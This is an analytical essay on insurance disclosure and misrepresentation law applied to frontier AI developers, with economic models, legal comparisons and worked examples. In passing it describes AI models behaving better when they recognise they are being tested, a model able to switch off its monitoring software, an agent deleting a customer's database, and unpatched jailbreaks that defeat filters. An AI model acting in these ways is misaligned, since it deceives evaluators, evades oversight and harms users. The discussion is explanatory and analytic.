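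L drops out of the final formula because a larger policy increases the saving and the penalty in the same proportion, so buying more cover doesn't make a developer more honest. The share of lies an insurer must catch depends on how far the developer understates its risk. An insurer that catches 30% of lies can deter a developer from calling a 4% risk 3%, but it would have to catch more than 90% to deter the developer from calling that risk 0.4%. Big lies may be easier to catch, though.

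The threshold rises only slightly, to about 76%, if the insurer has to refund the premium when it rescinds, because the liar gets its $3 million back. It stays at 75% if the insurer would have refused to cover the developer had it known the truth. The liar then pays $3 million for cover that would be worth $12 million if the insurer never caught it, so lying is profitable if the insurer catches fewer than three lies in four.

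That standard is hard to meet, because q is the chance that the insurer investigates, finds the false answer, proves its case and then refuses to pay rather than settle. If each of those four steps had a 90% chance of happening, q would be only about 66%.

A cautious developer needs less of a threat because it would lose its cover when it most needed it, which is why the threshold was 49% in the earlier example. But if the same developer expected an honest answer to leave it uninsured, caution would make it more tempted to lie, and the threshold would be about 83%. For a company whose shareholders hold many investments, 75% is probably the better guide, although possible prosecution for fraud, higher premiums later and a dislike of lying would all lower it.

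### Will the insurer check?

In Dixit's model, the insurer promises to check a share of claims and keeps its promise. A real insurer has a commitment problem. Once a claim has arrived, it may not want to check, because checking costs money and will find nothing if every buyer has told the truth. But if insurers stop checking, buyers can lie safely.

Picard (2009), in *Costly risk verification without commitment in competitive insurance markets*, kept Dixit's assumption that buyers know their own risk but dropped the assumption that insurers promise in advance to check claims. Insurers can still pay to check after a claim and void the policy of anyone who lied, but they do so only when they expect it to save them money. If checking would not save money in a fully honest market, the threat can remain credible only if some high-risk buyers lie and insurers check some claims. Enough buyers must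 lie to make checking worthwhile, and insurers must check often enough that lying is no better than telling the truth. Low-risk buyers pay for this because their premiums have to cover the liars who aren't caught.

The problem should be milder for large claims. If checking an application costs $3 million in lawyers and experts, an insurer facing a $300 million claim will want to check whenever it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the developer lied. With a $2 million claim, it would not check even if it were sure the developer had lied, because checking would cost more than paying the claim.

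But an insurer with $300 million to save also has a reason to look for faults in an honest application. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment and Nitpicky Behaviors in Insurance*, modelled an insurer that can spend effort on finding reasons to cut a truthful claim. They argue that a promise not to nitpick is believable for small claims but much less so for large ones. In their model, buyers who expect nitpicking prefer cheaper policies that cover less of the loss, and the insurer earns less profit than if it could commit to not nitpicking. They also cite 136,232 complaints about American property and casualty insurers between 2005 and 2011. About 73% concerned claim settlement, and the consumer won nearly 60% of those. That suggests that many of the disputes involved honest customers, though people who complain are not a random sample.

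Insurers weaken the incentive to be honest when they nitpick, because an honest developer may then lose its claim too. If premiums stay the same, the break-even test depends on the difference between a dishonest developer's chance of losing its claim and an honest developer's. If insurers refused 10% of honest claims, they would have to refuse 85% of dishonest ones to reach break-even, rather than the 75% needed if they refused no honest claims.

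A complete ban on nitpicking might still be a mistake. Bourgeon and Picard found that when insurers can't commit to auditing claims, letting them reduce payouts on some honest claims gives them a reason to audit, because an audit can then recover its cost even when it finds no fraud. In their model, the best reductions are limited in size.

*Postclaim Underwriting and the Verification of Insured Information* (Bisco, McCullough and Nyce, 2019) studied denied and resisted claims in American life insurance and found signs that some insurers rely on checking after a claim while others do not. If liability insurers differ in the same way, a developer with something to hide could look for one that rarely checks. But insurers needn't choose which claims to check at random. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) covers models in which they check more often when they notice signs of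 fraud. A liar's chance of losing its claim can therefore be well above the share of all claims that an insurer investigates.

### What if the developer is honestly wrong?

The models so far assume that buyers know their own risk, which is doubtful for AI developers. A company may know how many incidents it has recorded but have little idea how likely its agents are to wipe a hospital's records next year. It may also have missed some incidents. Voiding its policy over an honest mistake takes away the protection it paid for, and does little to deter companies that know the truth from lying.

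*On the Role of Good Faith in Insurance Contracting* (Dixit and Picard, 2002) models buyers who each receive an imperfect signal about their own risk. The insurer can check the true risk, the signal, or both. In this model, full voiding is still the best rule if false signals are rare enough, because an honest buyer is then unlikely to lose its cover by mistake.

They also concluded that if proving whether a false statement was innocent would cost both sides the same, the insurer should bear the burden of proof, because the buyer can't insure against the cost of proving its own innocence. The burden should move to the buyer only if proof would be sufficiently cheaper for the buyer. That might well be true of a developer with good internal records of who knew about an incident. English law nevertheless puts the burden on the insurer.

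A strict rule can also discourage insurers from investigating buyers before selling cover. In a short working paper, *Uberrimae Fidei and Adverse Selection*, Strauss (2008) assumes that an accident reveals the buyer's true risk at no cost and that courts always void the policy if the buyer understated it. If a developer sincerely believes that its risk is 1% when it is really 4%, the insurer can collect $3 million for cover that it will never have to honour. The insurer would therefore rather not correct the mistake before the sale, even if finding it cost nothing. Lord Mansfield made a similar complaint about Boehm, who took the premium without asking a question. Strauss argues that insurers would have a reason to investigate before selling if courts sometimes sided with buyers who had made mistakes. Competition should reduce the insurers' profits from such mistakes, but Strauss leaves that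 point for later work.

*Optimal Rules of Negligent Misrepresentation in Insurance Contract Law* (Lando, 2016) compares full rescission with milder rules. It discusses a Canadian case in which a woman who had seen a psychiatrist as a teenager applied for life insurance and denied ever having had a nervous or mental disorder. She died in a car accident unrelated to her psychiatric history, but the court still voided her policy.

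Lando supposes that such a woman had a 6% chance of dying before a certain age, while similar women without her condition had a 4% chance. A policy that pays 100 would fairly cost her 6, but she pays only 4. If the insurer checks every claim, the rules give these results:

| Rule for a negligent misstatement | What the insurer pays if she dies | Average payout for her premium of 4 |
|---|---|---|
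| Full rescission | 4, the refunded premium | 0.24 |
| Proportionate reduction | 66.7 | 4 |
| No payment if the hidden condition contributed to the death | 0 or 100 | 4 |
| Proportionate reduction, but only if the condition contributed | 66.7 or 100 | About 5.3 |
| Deduction of the unpaid premium | 98 | 5.88 |
| No reduction, as in Germany unless the negligence was gross | 100 | 6 |

Under the proportionate rule, she gets partial cover at a fair price if she is dishonest. Honesty would have got her full cover at a fair price, so she has a weak reason to be honest if she dislikes risk. Deducting the unpaid premium from the payout, which an American Law Institute draft proposed in 2013, gives her no reason to be honest, because she saves 2 for certain and repays it only if she dies.

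In Lando's full model, low-risk buyers always learn that they are low-risk, but some high-risk buyers wrongly believe that they are low-risk too. After a claim, the insurer can check the buyer's true risk but not what the buyer believed. Lando first assumes, like Dixit, that insurers can commit to a rate of checking. A milder rule then works better than a stricter one if checks are cheap enough and if checking every claim would still deter lying under the milder rule. The stricter rule works better if checks are expensive enough.

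For the two cautious developers from earlier, voiding deters lying if the insurer catches 49% of lies, and a proportionate reduction deters it if the insurer catches 76%. A developer that had understated its risk by the same amount by mistake would be equally well off under either rule at these detection rates. But the insurer would save an average of $171 million on each of that developer's losses with proportionate reduction and only $148 million with voiding, because voiding occasionally ruins the developer, which hurts it more than it helps the insurer. With proportionate reduction, more of what the developer gives up reaches the insurer, and competition leads the insurer to pass it on as lower premiums. Proportionate reduction requires more checking, but if one claimant in ten had made this mistake, it would still be better as long as each check cost less than about $8.5 million.

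If insurers can't commit in advance to how often they check claims, a strict rule may lead them to check too much. With every claim, an honest buyer then risks losing all cover over a slip, and Lando shows that buyers who dislike risk strongly enough would be better off with a lenient rule and no checks. In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, an American life insurer began selling policies that it could no longer challenge after a set period, because customers feared losing their cover over inadvertent mistakes. But if checks are so expensive that insurers would never make them in an honest market, some buyers have to lie to make checking worthwhile. The strictest rule is then best because it needs the fewest liars.

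Even an honest buyer may prefer a strict rule. Lando describes a 1991 model by Gravelle in which buyers who know they might be mistaken still accept harsh penalties, because the penalties keep dishonest buyers out of the cheap policy and so hold down the premium. This argument works best when buyers know the rule, as a large company with a broker probably does.

For a developer's liability policy, a few million dollars spent on checking is small compared with a $300 million claim, and honest mistakes are likely. On Lando's reasoning, both points favour a milder rule for mistakes, but a dishonest developer can pass off a lie as a mistake.

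### Proportionate remedies and proof of intent

Suppose the reckless developer lies about its risk and has its $300 million accident, and the insurer finds the false answer but can't show that it was deliberate or reckless. If the insurer would still have offered cover, but at a higher premium, Schedule 1 of the Insurance Act 2015 lets it reduce the payout in proportion to the premium paid. The developer paid a quarter of the right premium, so it receives $75 million and loses the other $225 million.

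The chance of an accident is 4%, so the lie costs the developer an average of q × 4% × $225 million, or q × $9 million, and saves it $9 million in premium. If the insurer caught every lie, the average loss would equal the saving. At any lower detection rate, the developer comes out ahead on average by lying. The risk of losing $225 million might still deter a cautious developer, but not one that looks only at average costs.

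In England, then, deterrence depends heavily on proving that the breach was deliberate or reckless. If the insurer could prove this in half the cases where it found a false answer, it would have to find about 86% of them to make honesty pay. If it could prove it in only one case in ten, it would have to find about 97%. (These figures assume that the insurer would have charged more rather than refused the risk.)

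A developer that intends to mislead its insurer therefore has a reason to make the falsehood look like a clerical error. It might have someone who has never seen an incident report fill in the form. This would not help in California, where a developer can lose its cover even for an innocent misstatement. It would work best in Washington State, where the remedy usually depends on intent to deceive. Even if an insurer there found every false answer, it would have to prove intent in more than 75% of cases for the threat of losing cover to make honesty pay.

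### When the owners have little to lose

Like the standard models, the break-even test also assumes that the developer can pay for an uninsured loss. Dionne, Fombaron and Mimra (2023) explain in *Adverse Selection in Insurance* that economists usually assume that the buyer has more wealth than it could lose, in order to avoid the problem of bankruptcy.

Shareholders normally can't lose more than their company is worth. Suppose the reckless developer has only $60 million of assets. If the insurer voids its policy after a $300 million accident, the owners lose $60 million and the victims go without most of their compensation. Even if the insurer caught every lie, lying would cost the owners only $2.4 million on average (4% of $60 million) and save them $9 million in premium. With these numbers, the threat can't work at all unless the developer has more than $225 million of assets.

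Richer developers have the same problem with larger accidents. A company worth $20 billion that causes $50 billion of harm will go bankrupt whether or not its insurer pays out $300 million, so its owners have no reason to fear losing that cover in a catastrophe. The threat of a voided policy gives developers a reason to be truthful about facts that affect the chance of smaller accidents, such as how often an agent breaks into outside systems, but much less reason to be truthful about a capability that would matter only in a catastrophe.

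Finally, the premium has to depend on the developer's answers. If an insurer sets its price by revenue alone, a developer with seven serious incidents pays the same as a rival with the same revenue and none. The first developer has little to gain by lying, but its rival gets no reward for its good record or for testing its models carefully enough to know that the record is accurate. If the first developer lies anyway, the insurer will struggle to prove that the lie made any difference.

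## Which facts about an AI system would have to be disclosed?

An insurer can charge more for a bad safety record only if it finds out about the record. England and California require a developer to volunteer material facts, while New York and most other states generally leave it to the insurer to ask.

Norton Rose Fulbright (2018) reports that in New York an incomplete answer counts as a misrepresentation, so a developer asked to list its incidents has to list all of them. It adds that if the insurer never asked about a fact, the insurer can rescind the policy only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer concealed the fact fraudulently or in bad faith, which is a higher standard than in most civil cases.

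No court seems to have applied any of these rules to a frontier AI model, so the answers below are inferred from the general tests.

### Five kinds of fact

Whether a fact is material depends on what the policy covers. A model's ability to break into hospital networks matters a great deal to an insurer that covers damage to other people's systems, but very little to one that covers only copyright claims. The examples here assume a broad liability policy.

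Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a network. A high score bears directly on how large a claim could get, so an English developer should volunteer it. Middling scores are harder to judge. The *Insurance Act 2015* lists "special or unusual facts relating to the risk" among its examples of what may be material, which suggests a rough rule that developers should disclose a middling score if it surprised them. For example, if a developer's staff expected a score of 10% and got 60%, the insurer would probably want to know.

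Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors meant to stop people from misusing a capable model. It is well known in the field that users can sometimes get around them with a "jailbreak", so a developer needn't tell its insurer that jailbreaks exist. But in England, if the developer knows of a particular method that reliably defeats its biology filter and hasn't fixed the problem, it should disclose that. Sending the method itself to a broker would be unwise, because the broker might forward it to a dozen underwriters. The Act lets the developer say just enough to prompt further questions, so it could report that an unpatched jailbreak exists, say what it defeats, and offer to demonstrate it to the insurer's technical adviser.

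Past incidents are the easiest category, since any liability insurer would want to know that an agent had deleted a customer's database. Near misses are harder because a large developer may record thousands of them. The scrap dealer Cometsambre lost its cover over five fires that had never led to a claim on the policy, so an event can be material even if it cost the insurer nothing. But listing every command that a monitor blocked would make the serious cases hard to find. A summary by type and severity, with a detailed account of the worst few, would serve the insurer better and fit the Act's requirement that a presentation be clear and accessible.

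A security breach that at first harms only the developer can later lead to claims against it. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and anyone the thief harms may sue the developer. Even if those lawsuits fail, a liability insurer will usually pay to defend them. An English developer should therefore disclose the theft without being asked, even if no customer has suffered yet.

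Insurers are least likely to know about models that a developer uses internally before release. A developer might use such a model for months to write code and run experiments, with access to the internet. In England, the developer should tell the insurer about the model without being asked if it can affect outside systems, or if the company plans to sell it during the policy year. If the model runs in a sealed environment and the policy covers only products supplied to customers, its existence may well be immaterial.

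A developer in California would have to volunteer much the same facts, provided it actually knew them and the insurer couldn't find them out. What a developer in New York would have to disclose depends almost entirely on what the application form asks.

### What insurers ask

Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp.'s *Integrated Technology E&O and Cyber Risk Application* (2025) is an ordinary American insurance form for technology companies. ("E&O" stands for errors and omissions, meaning professional mistakes.) Its eight pages include detailed questions about firewalls, backups and wire transfers, but only two items mention AI. Applicants estimate the percentage of their revenue that comes from AI software and services and, if they want media cover, state whether they use generative AI to produce original content.

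A more general question could bring out some of the important facts. The applicant must state whether its chief executive, chairperson, chief financial officer, president or risk manager knows of any circumstance, incident or security breach that could give rise to a covered claim. Only the knowledge of people in those roles counts, so the company can truthfully answer no if only its head of safety knows about a jailbreak.

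| Kind of fact | Must an English applicant volunteer it? | Would Philadelphia's form bring it out for a New York applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | Yes, if they are high or surprising and unpublished | Probably not |
| Safeguard failures | Yes, if they are specific and unfixed | Only if one of the five officers knows and a claim could follow |
| Incidents and near misses | Yes, though a summary will do for minor ones | Incidents often, near misses seldom |
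| Security breaches | Yes, if serious | Usually, if one of the five officers knows |
| Internal models | Yes, if they can affect outsiders or will soon be on sale | Probably not, since they earn no revenue |

The AI section of the *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application*, an online form for companies that sell AI products, has yes-or-no questions on topics such as web scraping and whether customers can retrain the models, but none on test results or safeguards. One question is whether the applicant develops its own models, fine-tunes other people's, or relies on models that others host. Practically every AI company would correctly answer "yes", including a frontier developer and a two-person start-up that rents its model from one.

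Most of the longer lists of questions are for companies that use AI rather than develop it. *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, published in February 2026 by the British law firm Browne Jacobson, covers matters such as how solicitors catch invented case citations. In *The AI Insurance Application Playbook*, Sneider (2026) compiled 20 questions from insurers' and brokers' publications and found no insurer that asks them all. One is whether the company follows a recognised standard for managing AI risk, such as the US government's NIST framework or ISO 42001. These standards mostly concern how a company organises its work, so a developer could follow one faithfully, say so on the form, and still have an alarming test result that it hasn't disclosed. Sneider, a consultant who advises companies on such applications, also says that insurers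 no longer accept unsupported answers and want logs and screenshots. That may be true of some insurers, but Philadelphia's form still consists largely of boxes to tick.

Specialist AI insurers come closer to asking the right questions. An underwriter at Relm told Intelligent Insurer that it looks at human oversight, the source and licensing of training data, and whether testing continues after a product's release. Armilla, a start-up that sells AI liability cover, relies less on what applicants say. Its chief executive says it can estimate a model's probability of failing by examining the model (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). An insurer that does its own tests doesn't need to trust the applicant's score, but it would still need the applicant to disclose incidents and any models the insurer wasn't shown.

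Vague questions cause trouble later because an insurer alleging misrepresentation has to prove that the answer was false. In Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, lawyers point out that Philadelphia's form doesn't meaningfully define AI, and that insurers may not say what period a question covers or whether it includes other companies' systems. They recommend that applicants agree on a definition with the insurer and date their answers. This would help honest applicants, but also insurers, who could then show exactly what an applicant had claimed.

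Suppose a form asks, "Do you test your models for safety?" A developer that ran one test on one model two years ago can answer yes. After a loss, the insurer will say it meant current models and serious tests, and the developer will reply that the insurer could have written that in the question. *5 Issues for Policyholders Pursuing Recovery Litigation To Consider* (Skidmore, 2024) notes that courts traditionally resolve ambiguous policy wording against the insurer that drafted it. A developer would ask the court to treat an ambiguous question on a form the same way.

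Answers also go out of date. A refusal rate measured in January may be wrong for the version on sale in March, but the January answer was not a misrepresentation if it was correct when the contract began. The insurer needs the version number and the test date to know what the answer covers.

An English insurer that asks a narrow question can weaken its position on matters it didn't ask about. If it asked only what five officers knew, a developer could argue that it had waived information about what everyone else knew. The developer could also argue that the omitted fact would have made no difference. If software set the premium, Skidmore thinks materiality becomes a more objective question, and Norton Rose Fulbright expects an inquiry into what the program would have done. If the program had no field for test results, the developer could argue that disclosing them would not have changed the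 premium.

### Whose knowledge counts?

The employee who signs a frontier developer's insurance form may never have seen a capability test. Under section 4 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, a company knows only what its senior management and the individuals responsible for its insurance know. Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how the company runs its activities. According to the official notes to the Act, courts are expected to read both categories fairly narrowly. Senior management probably includes a head of safety who can delay a release, but not a researcher who runs the tests.

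According to the notes, however, the people responsible for the insurance include any employee who helps to collect the data for it. If the risk manager asks a researcher to draft the answers about testing, the company may therefore be taken to know everything relevant that the researcher knows, including a finding that the researcher left out.

A company would gain little by keeping the researcher away from the form, because it also "ought to know" what a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed. That includes information held by others, such as an outside testing firm. Clyde & Co (2015) explains that what is reasonable depends on the size, nature and complexity of the business. A frontier developer would struggle to defend a search that left out its safety and security teams.

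Suppose a researcher finds that a model can switch off its monitoring software, saves the result in the team's shared folder, and tells nobody. The company ought to know about it, because a reasonable search would have included asking the team for its recent results. If the finding exists only in the researcher's private notes, and the researcher says nothing when asked, the company has a better case that it could not have been expected to know.

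The notes also draw on older cases about what a search can be expected to reveal. An employee may not be expected to confess to negligence, so a company might not be taken to know that an engineer had accidentally disabled a filter and covered it up. But if an employee has a duty to pass on certain information, as an AI developer's incident officer would, the company may well be taken to know it even if the employee fails to report it.

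AI developers face an unusual problem because their own software may hold the relevant information. Norton Rose Fulbright imagines a company whose AI system fills in the insurance application and, because of a glitch, omits something that an executive knew the insurer wanted to hear. The firm thinks a New York insurer would find it exceedingly difficult to rescind the policy, since nobody intended to deceive it. In England, the executive's knowledge would count as the company's, and an innocent omission would still breach the duty of disclosure.

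If a monitoring program had detected the problem but no person had noticed it, disclosure under English law would depend on whether a reasonable search of the developer's information would have revealed it. Section 4 attributes the knowledge of "individuals" to the company, which presumably excludes a monitoring program, but the program's alerts are information held within the organisation. A developer would have trouble arguing that searching its own logs was impractical if it sells a model that can read a million log entries overnight.

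### Can a developer gain by not testing?

The reasonable search covers available information, and section 4 doesn't require anyone to create more. For example, a developer that has never tested whether its model can design a pathogen has no test score to disclose.

Under section 6, individuals count as knowing what they suspected and would have known if they had not deliberately avoided confirming it. Lawyers call this blind-eye knowledge. If a research director sees early signs that a model is good at virology and cancels the full test so that there will be nothing to report, the company probably can't plead ignorance. If the director has no particular suspicion and cancels the test to save $2 million, section 6 doesn't apply.

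The lack of testing may itself have to be disclosed. When other leading developers run such tests and publish the results, a prudent insurer would want to know that this one hasn't. An English developer should therefore volunteer that it hasn't run the tests, and so should a Californian one if the insurer can't find that out itself. In New York, a developer doesn't have to mention this unless asked, so it can save the cost of the test and avoid a higher premium.

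An insurer can remove most of the advantage of not testing by listing the tests it cares about, asking for the date and result of each, and charging the same premium for a missing result as for a bad one. Developers would then have a reason to run a test whenever they expected a better result.

### Facts, opinions and misleading tests

"The model completed 12 of 50 intrusion tasks" is a statement of fact. In England, it must be substantially correct, meaning that a prudent insurer would not consider the difference between the statement and the truth material. The developer would not be in breach if the real number was 13, but it would be if the number was 30, even if someone had copied the wrong column by mistake.

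A developer's statement of belief, such as "We judge the risk to be low", only has to be made in good faith. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, contains both statements of fact and statements of belief. Anthropic reported as a test result that, as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated. Anthropic also gave its opinion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend, was low. A later catastrophe wouldn't by itself prove that the company had misrepresented that opinion or anything else.

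A developer can't substitute an honest opinion for the facts behind it. If it tells an English insurer that the risk is low but omits the one test that suggests otherwise, its presentation of the risk may be unfair even if the opinion is sincere.

Opinions can also become outdated. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, cited an assessment that another of its models posed "very low" alignment risk. By September, the company's overall assessment for Opus 5.5 was "low". If a developer changed its mind in this way and then copied the older phrase into an insurance form, it would be stating a belief it no longer held.

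Statements about thresholds are harder to classify, because whether a model crosses one depends partly on where the developer has set it. In the September card, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, criticised Anthropic for changing its description of the higher threshold from significantly helping people who want such weapons to functionally replacing scarce human experts. Mowshowitz considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and objected to the company calling the change a clarification. Either way, an underwriter who asks whether a model exceeds the developer's threshold should also ask for the scores, because the developer can change the answer to the first question by redefining the threshold.

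The scope of a test matters as well. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, had tested the model before release. METR (2026) describes its work as a preliminary evaluation focused on whether the model would speed up AI research. METR had 10 business days of access, used five tasks for its capability testing, and did not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the evaluation summary before METR approved it. A developer in the same position could truthfully tell an insurer that METR had evaluated its model, but not that METR had found it safe.

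Even a careful test can mislead the developer itself, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they do with real users. For example, a model might refuse 990 of 1,000 test requests for help with attacking hospitals, but only 700 of every 1,000 such requests in ordinary use.

If the developer told the insurer that "the model refuses 99% of these requests", it made a false statement of fact. Because the developer believed the statement, an English insurer would have only the remedies for innocent breaches. If the developer had written that "the model refused 99% of these requests in our October test", the statement would be true, and the insurer would have to argue that the developer knew, or ought to have known, of some reason to distrust the result.

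If the model's written reasoning in the test included remarks that the scenario looked artificial, an insurer would want to know that when deciding how much weight to give the 99% figure. A developer that withholds those remarks has a non-disclosure problem even though its statement about the test is accurate.

### What does the insurer already know?

Section 5 of the Insurance Act 2015 sets out what counts as the insurer's own knowledge, which a developer needn't volunteer. An insurer *knows* what the people deciding on the risk know. It *ought to know* what its other staff or agents should have told those people, and any information it holds that is readily available to them. If the insurer's claims department handled a break-in by one of the developer's AI agents last year, the underwriter can't complain that the developer didn't mention it again.

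The presumption in section 5 matters more for published material. An insurer is presumed to know what is common knowledge, and what an insurer offering that class of insurance to that kind of business would reasonably be expected to know in the ordinary course of business. Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card on 22 September 2026. An insurer that sold liability cover to frontier developers in December 2026 would struggle to claim it did not know the card existed. It would probably be presumed to know the main findings in the executive summary, including the low refusal rate and the model's decline in multi-turn tests involving tracking and surveillance.

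An insurer may not be expected to know a detail deep inside the card. According to the official notes, many underwriters specialise in a type of insurance rather than an industry, and their knowledge of the industry may reasonably be limited to what is relevant to that type. A general technology insurer with one AI client might not be expected to have read any of the card. The developer can easily address this by attaching the card and pointing out the relevant pages.

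Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?*, published in July 2026, suggests that the presumption could expand. If most underwriters use AI tools that search public sources, a court might hold that an insurer should have known whatever such a tool would have found. The firm describes this as a significant legal change that courts have not yet considered. It seems a fairly natural reading of "reasonably be expected to know", at least for a document as prominent as a system card. It would also give developers a reason to publish bad results, because they could then stop worrying about whether they had told each insurer.

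Skidmore notes that some American policies define the "application" to include earlier submissions and outside documents such as financial statements and filings with regulators. An insurer could extend that definition to published system cards, and an error in a card might then count as a misrepresentation to the insurer.

The presumption also wouldn't cover anything the developer chose to leave out of the card or learned after publishing it. Those are the facts an insurer most needs to hear from the developer.

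### A renewal with two weeks to go

Suppose a developer's $100 million liability policy expires at the end of December. The developer and its insurer plan to sign a renewal on 15 December, to start on 1 January. English law treats a renewal as a new contract, so the developer must make a fair presentation again. On 20 November, it sends the insurer a summary that includes the sentence "None of our models has completed our network intrusion test."

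On 1 December, a safety researcher runs the test on an unreleased model. The company's engineers already use the model, and the company plans to sell it in February. The model gets full control of a simulated hospital network in 6 of 20 attempts. The researcher suspects a fault in the simulation, tells only the team leader, and schedules a repeat for January.

The sentence was true when the developer sent it, but it will be false on the day of signing. The Act lets an applicant withdraw or correct a statement until the contract is made. This developer should do so without waiting for the result to be repeated, because even an unconfirmed result can influence a prudent insurer. The developer is free to explain why it doubts the result.

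The risk manager, who doesn't know about the result, last spoke to the safety team on 10 November. Whether the company *ought to know* about it depends on whether a reasonable search would have included a second inquiry before signing. It probably would for a business whose products change every few weeks, since the inquiry might take one email. If the team leader mentions the result to the chief technology officer on 8 December, the company actually knows about it, so whether it ought to know no longer matters. If the risk manager hears a rumour and decides not to ask, that may count as blind-eye knowledge, and the insurer may be able to show that the breach was deliberate or reckless.

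The correction would fit on one page and should give the score, the suspected fault, the date of the repeat test, what the model can access from inside the company, and what would have to happen before its release. Suppose the insurer responds by raising the premium from $6 million to $8 million, so that honesty costs the developer $2 million. If the developer had instead said nothing through an innocent oversight and later faced a $100 million claim, it would have recovered $75 million, or nothing if the insurer could prove that the silence was deliberate or reckless.

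Now suppose New York law governs the policy and the developer uses Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp.'s *Integrated Technology E&O and Cyber Risk Renewal Application* (2025). This form has the same two AI questions as the form for new customers but omits the question about circumstances known to the five officers. The developer must explain any change in its operations over the past year, which might reveal the internal model but probably not its test score. Without the November summary, the developer could probably complete the form truthfully without disclosing the result, unless the insurer could prove fraudulent concealment.

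When the summary is attached, however, the developer has to correct the sentence about the intrusion test. The person signing declares, after reasonable inquiry, that the application and its attachments are true, and agrees to report any changes before the policy takes effect. That agreement lasts until 1 January, so it would also cover a result that arrived on 20 December, five days after the English duty had ended.

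A Californian developer would have to disclose the result even without the summary. In any of the three places, the developer could ask for a clause that reduces the premium if the January repeat shows the simulation was faulty. Without that clause, it may pay $2 million because of a bug, and its researchers may be slower to mention the next one.

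## Do AI developers hold insurance they would fear losing?

In the examples so far, developers had $100 million or $300 million of liability cover. The highest figure in press reports for OpenAI's actual cover is $300 million, and that figure is disputed.

People familiar with the policy told the Financial Times that OpenAI, which used the insurance broker Aon, had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). Another person said the figure was significantly lower, but all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI could lose in the lawsuits against it.

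Those lawsuits included copyright claims by authors and the New York Times that could cost billions of dollars, and a claim by the family of a teenager who died by suicide, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). The reports don't name the actual insurers. Semafor calls Aon the insurer, but Aon is a broker, which arranges cover and doesn't pay claims. The figure is also more than a year old. Liability policies usually last a year, so OpenAI has probably renewed or replaced this one since.

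Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, told the Financial Times that insurers broadly lack "enough capacity" for companies that provide models. Capacity is how much money insurers are willing to put at risk. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely all burn down at once. But a fault in one popular model could harm thousands of people in the same week, and they might all sue its developer.

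### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described its insurance in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company warned that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

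Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so they tend to list almost anything that could go wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in the same filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A statement that cover "may not" be enough for a disaster on that scale reveals very little about how much cover Anthropic has.

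The filing gives more detail about past events. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, that the company has given uncapped indemnities, and that its directors' insurance is getting more expensive.

A federal judge in San Francisco approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic had already been using its own money to help fund the settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The dispute was over how Anthropic had obtained books to train its models. An insurance form limited to dangerous capabilities and safety incidents would have missed this loss, however honestly Anthropic had filled it in.

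An indemnity is a promise to pay for someone else's loss, and an uncapped one has no upper limit. If a developer had given a bank an uncapped indemnity, and a publisher sued the bank over text the model wrote, the developer would have to cover the bank's loss, however large. Liability policies often exclude debts that a company owes only because it agreed to them in a contract, so the developer might have no insurance for this one. An insurer that does cover indemnities would want to know how many the developer has given and to whom. A risk manager can look up that information, unlike the chance of a catastrophe.

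Insurers have noticed the filing. The quoted phrase in the title of *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (Sellers, 2026) comes from the cyber chief at the insurer Liberty. An insurer that covers Anthropic now would struggle to argue later that it had never heard the company's risks might be too large to insure. But such a general warning wouldn't excuse Anthropic from disclosing a specific bad test result.

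### When the policy excludes AI

If a policy excludes a loss, the insurer pays nothing for it, whether or not the policyholder lied. Suppose a developer's chatbot persuades a user to take a dangerous dose of medicine, and the developer hides this from its insurer. A second user is then injured in the same way, but the policy excludes injuries caused by generative AI. Because the policy never covered this injury, the insurer can reject the claim without checking the application for grounds to void the policy.

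The developer also gained nothing by lying, because an insurer that won't pay for AI injuries has no reason to charge for them or ask about them. The exclusion therefore removes both the temptation to lie and the penalty for lying, but it also means that nobody at the insurer learns about the first user.

American insurers have had standard wording for such exclusions since January 2026, from ISO, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts policy wording for much of the industry. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional clauses. The table applies each to two possible claims.

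| Clause | Type of cover | A user is injured after following a chatbot's advice | A chatbot falsely calls a surgeon a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Not excluded | Excluded |
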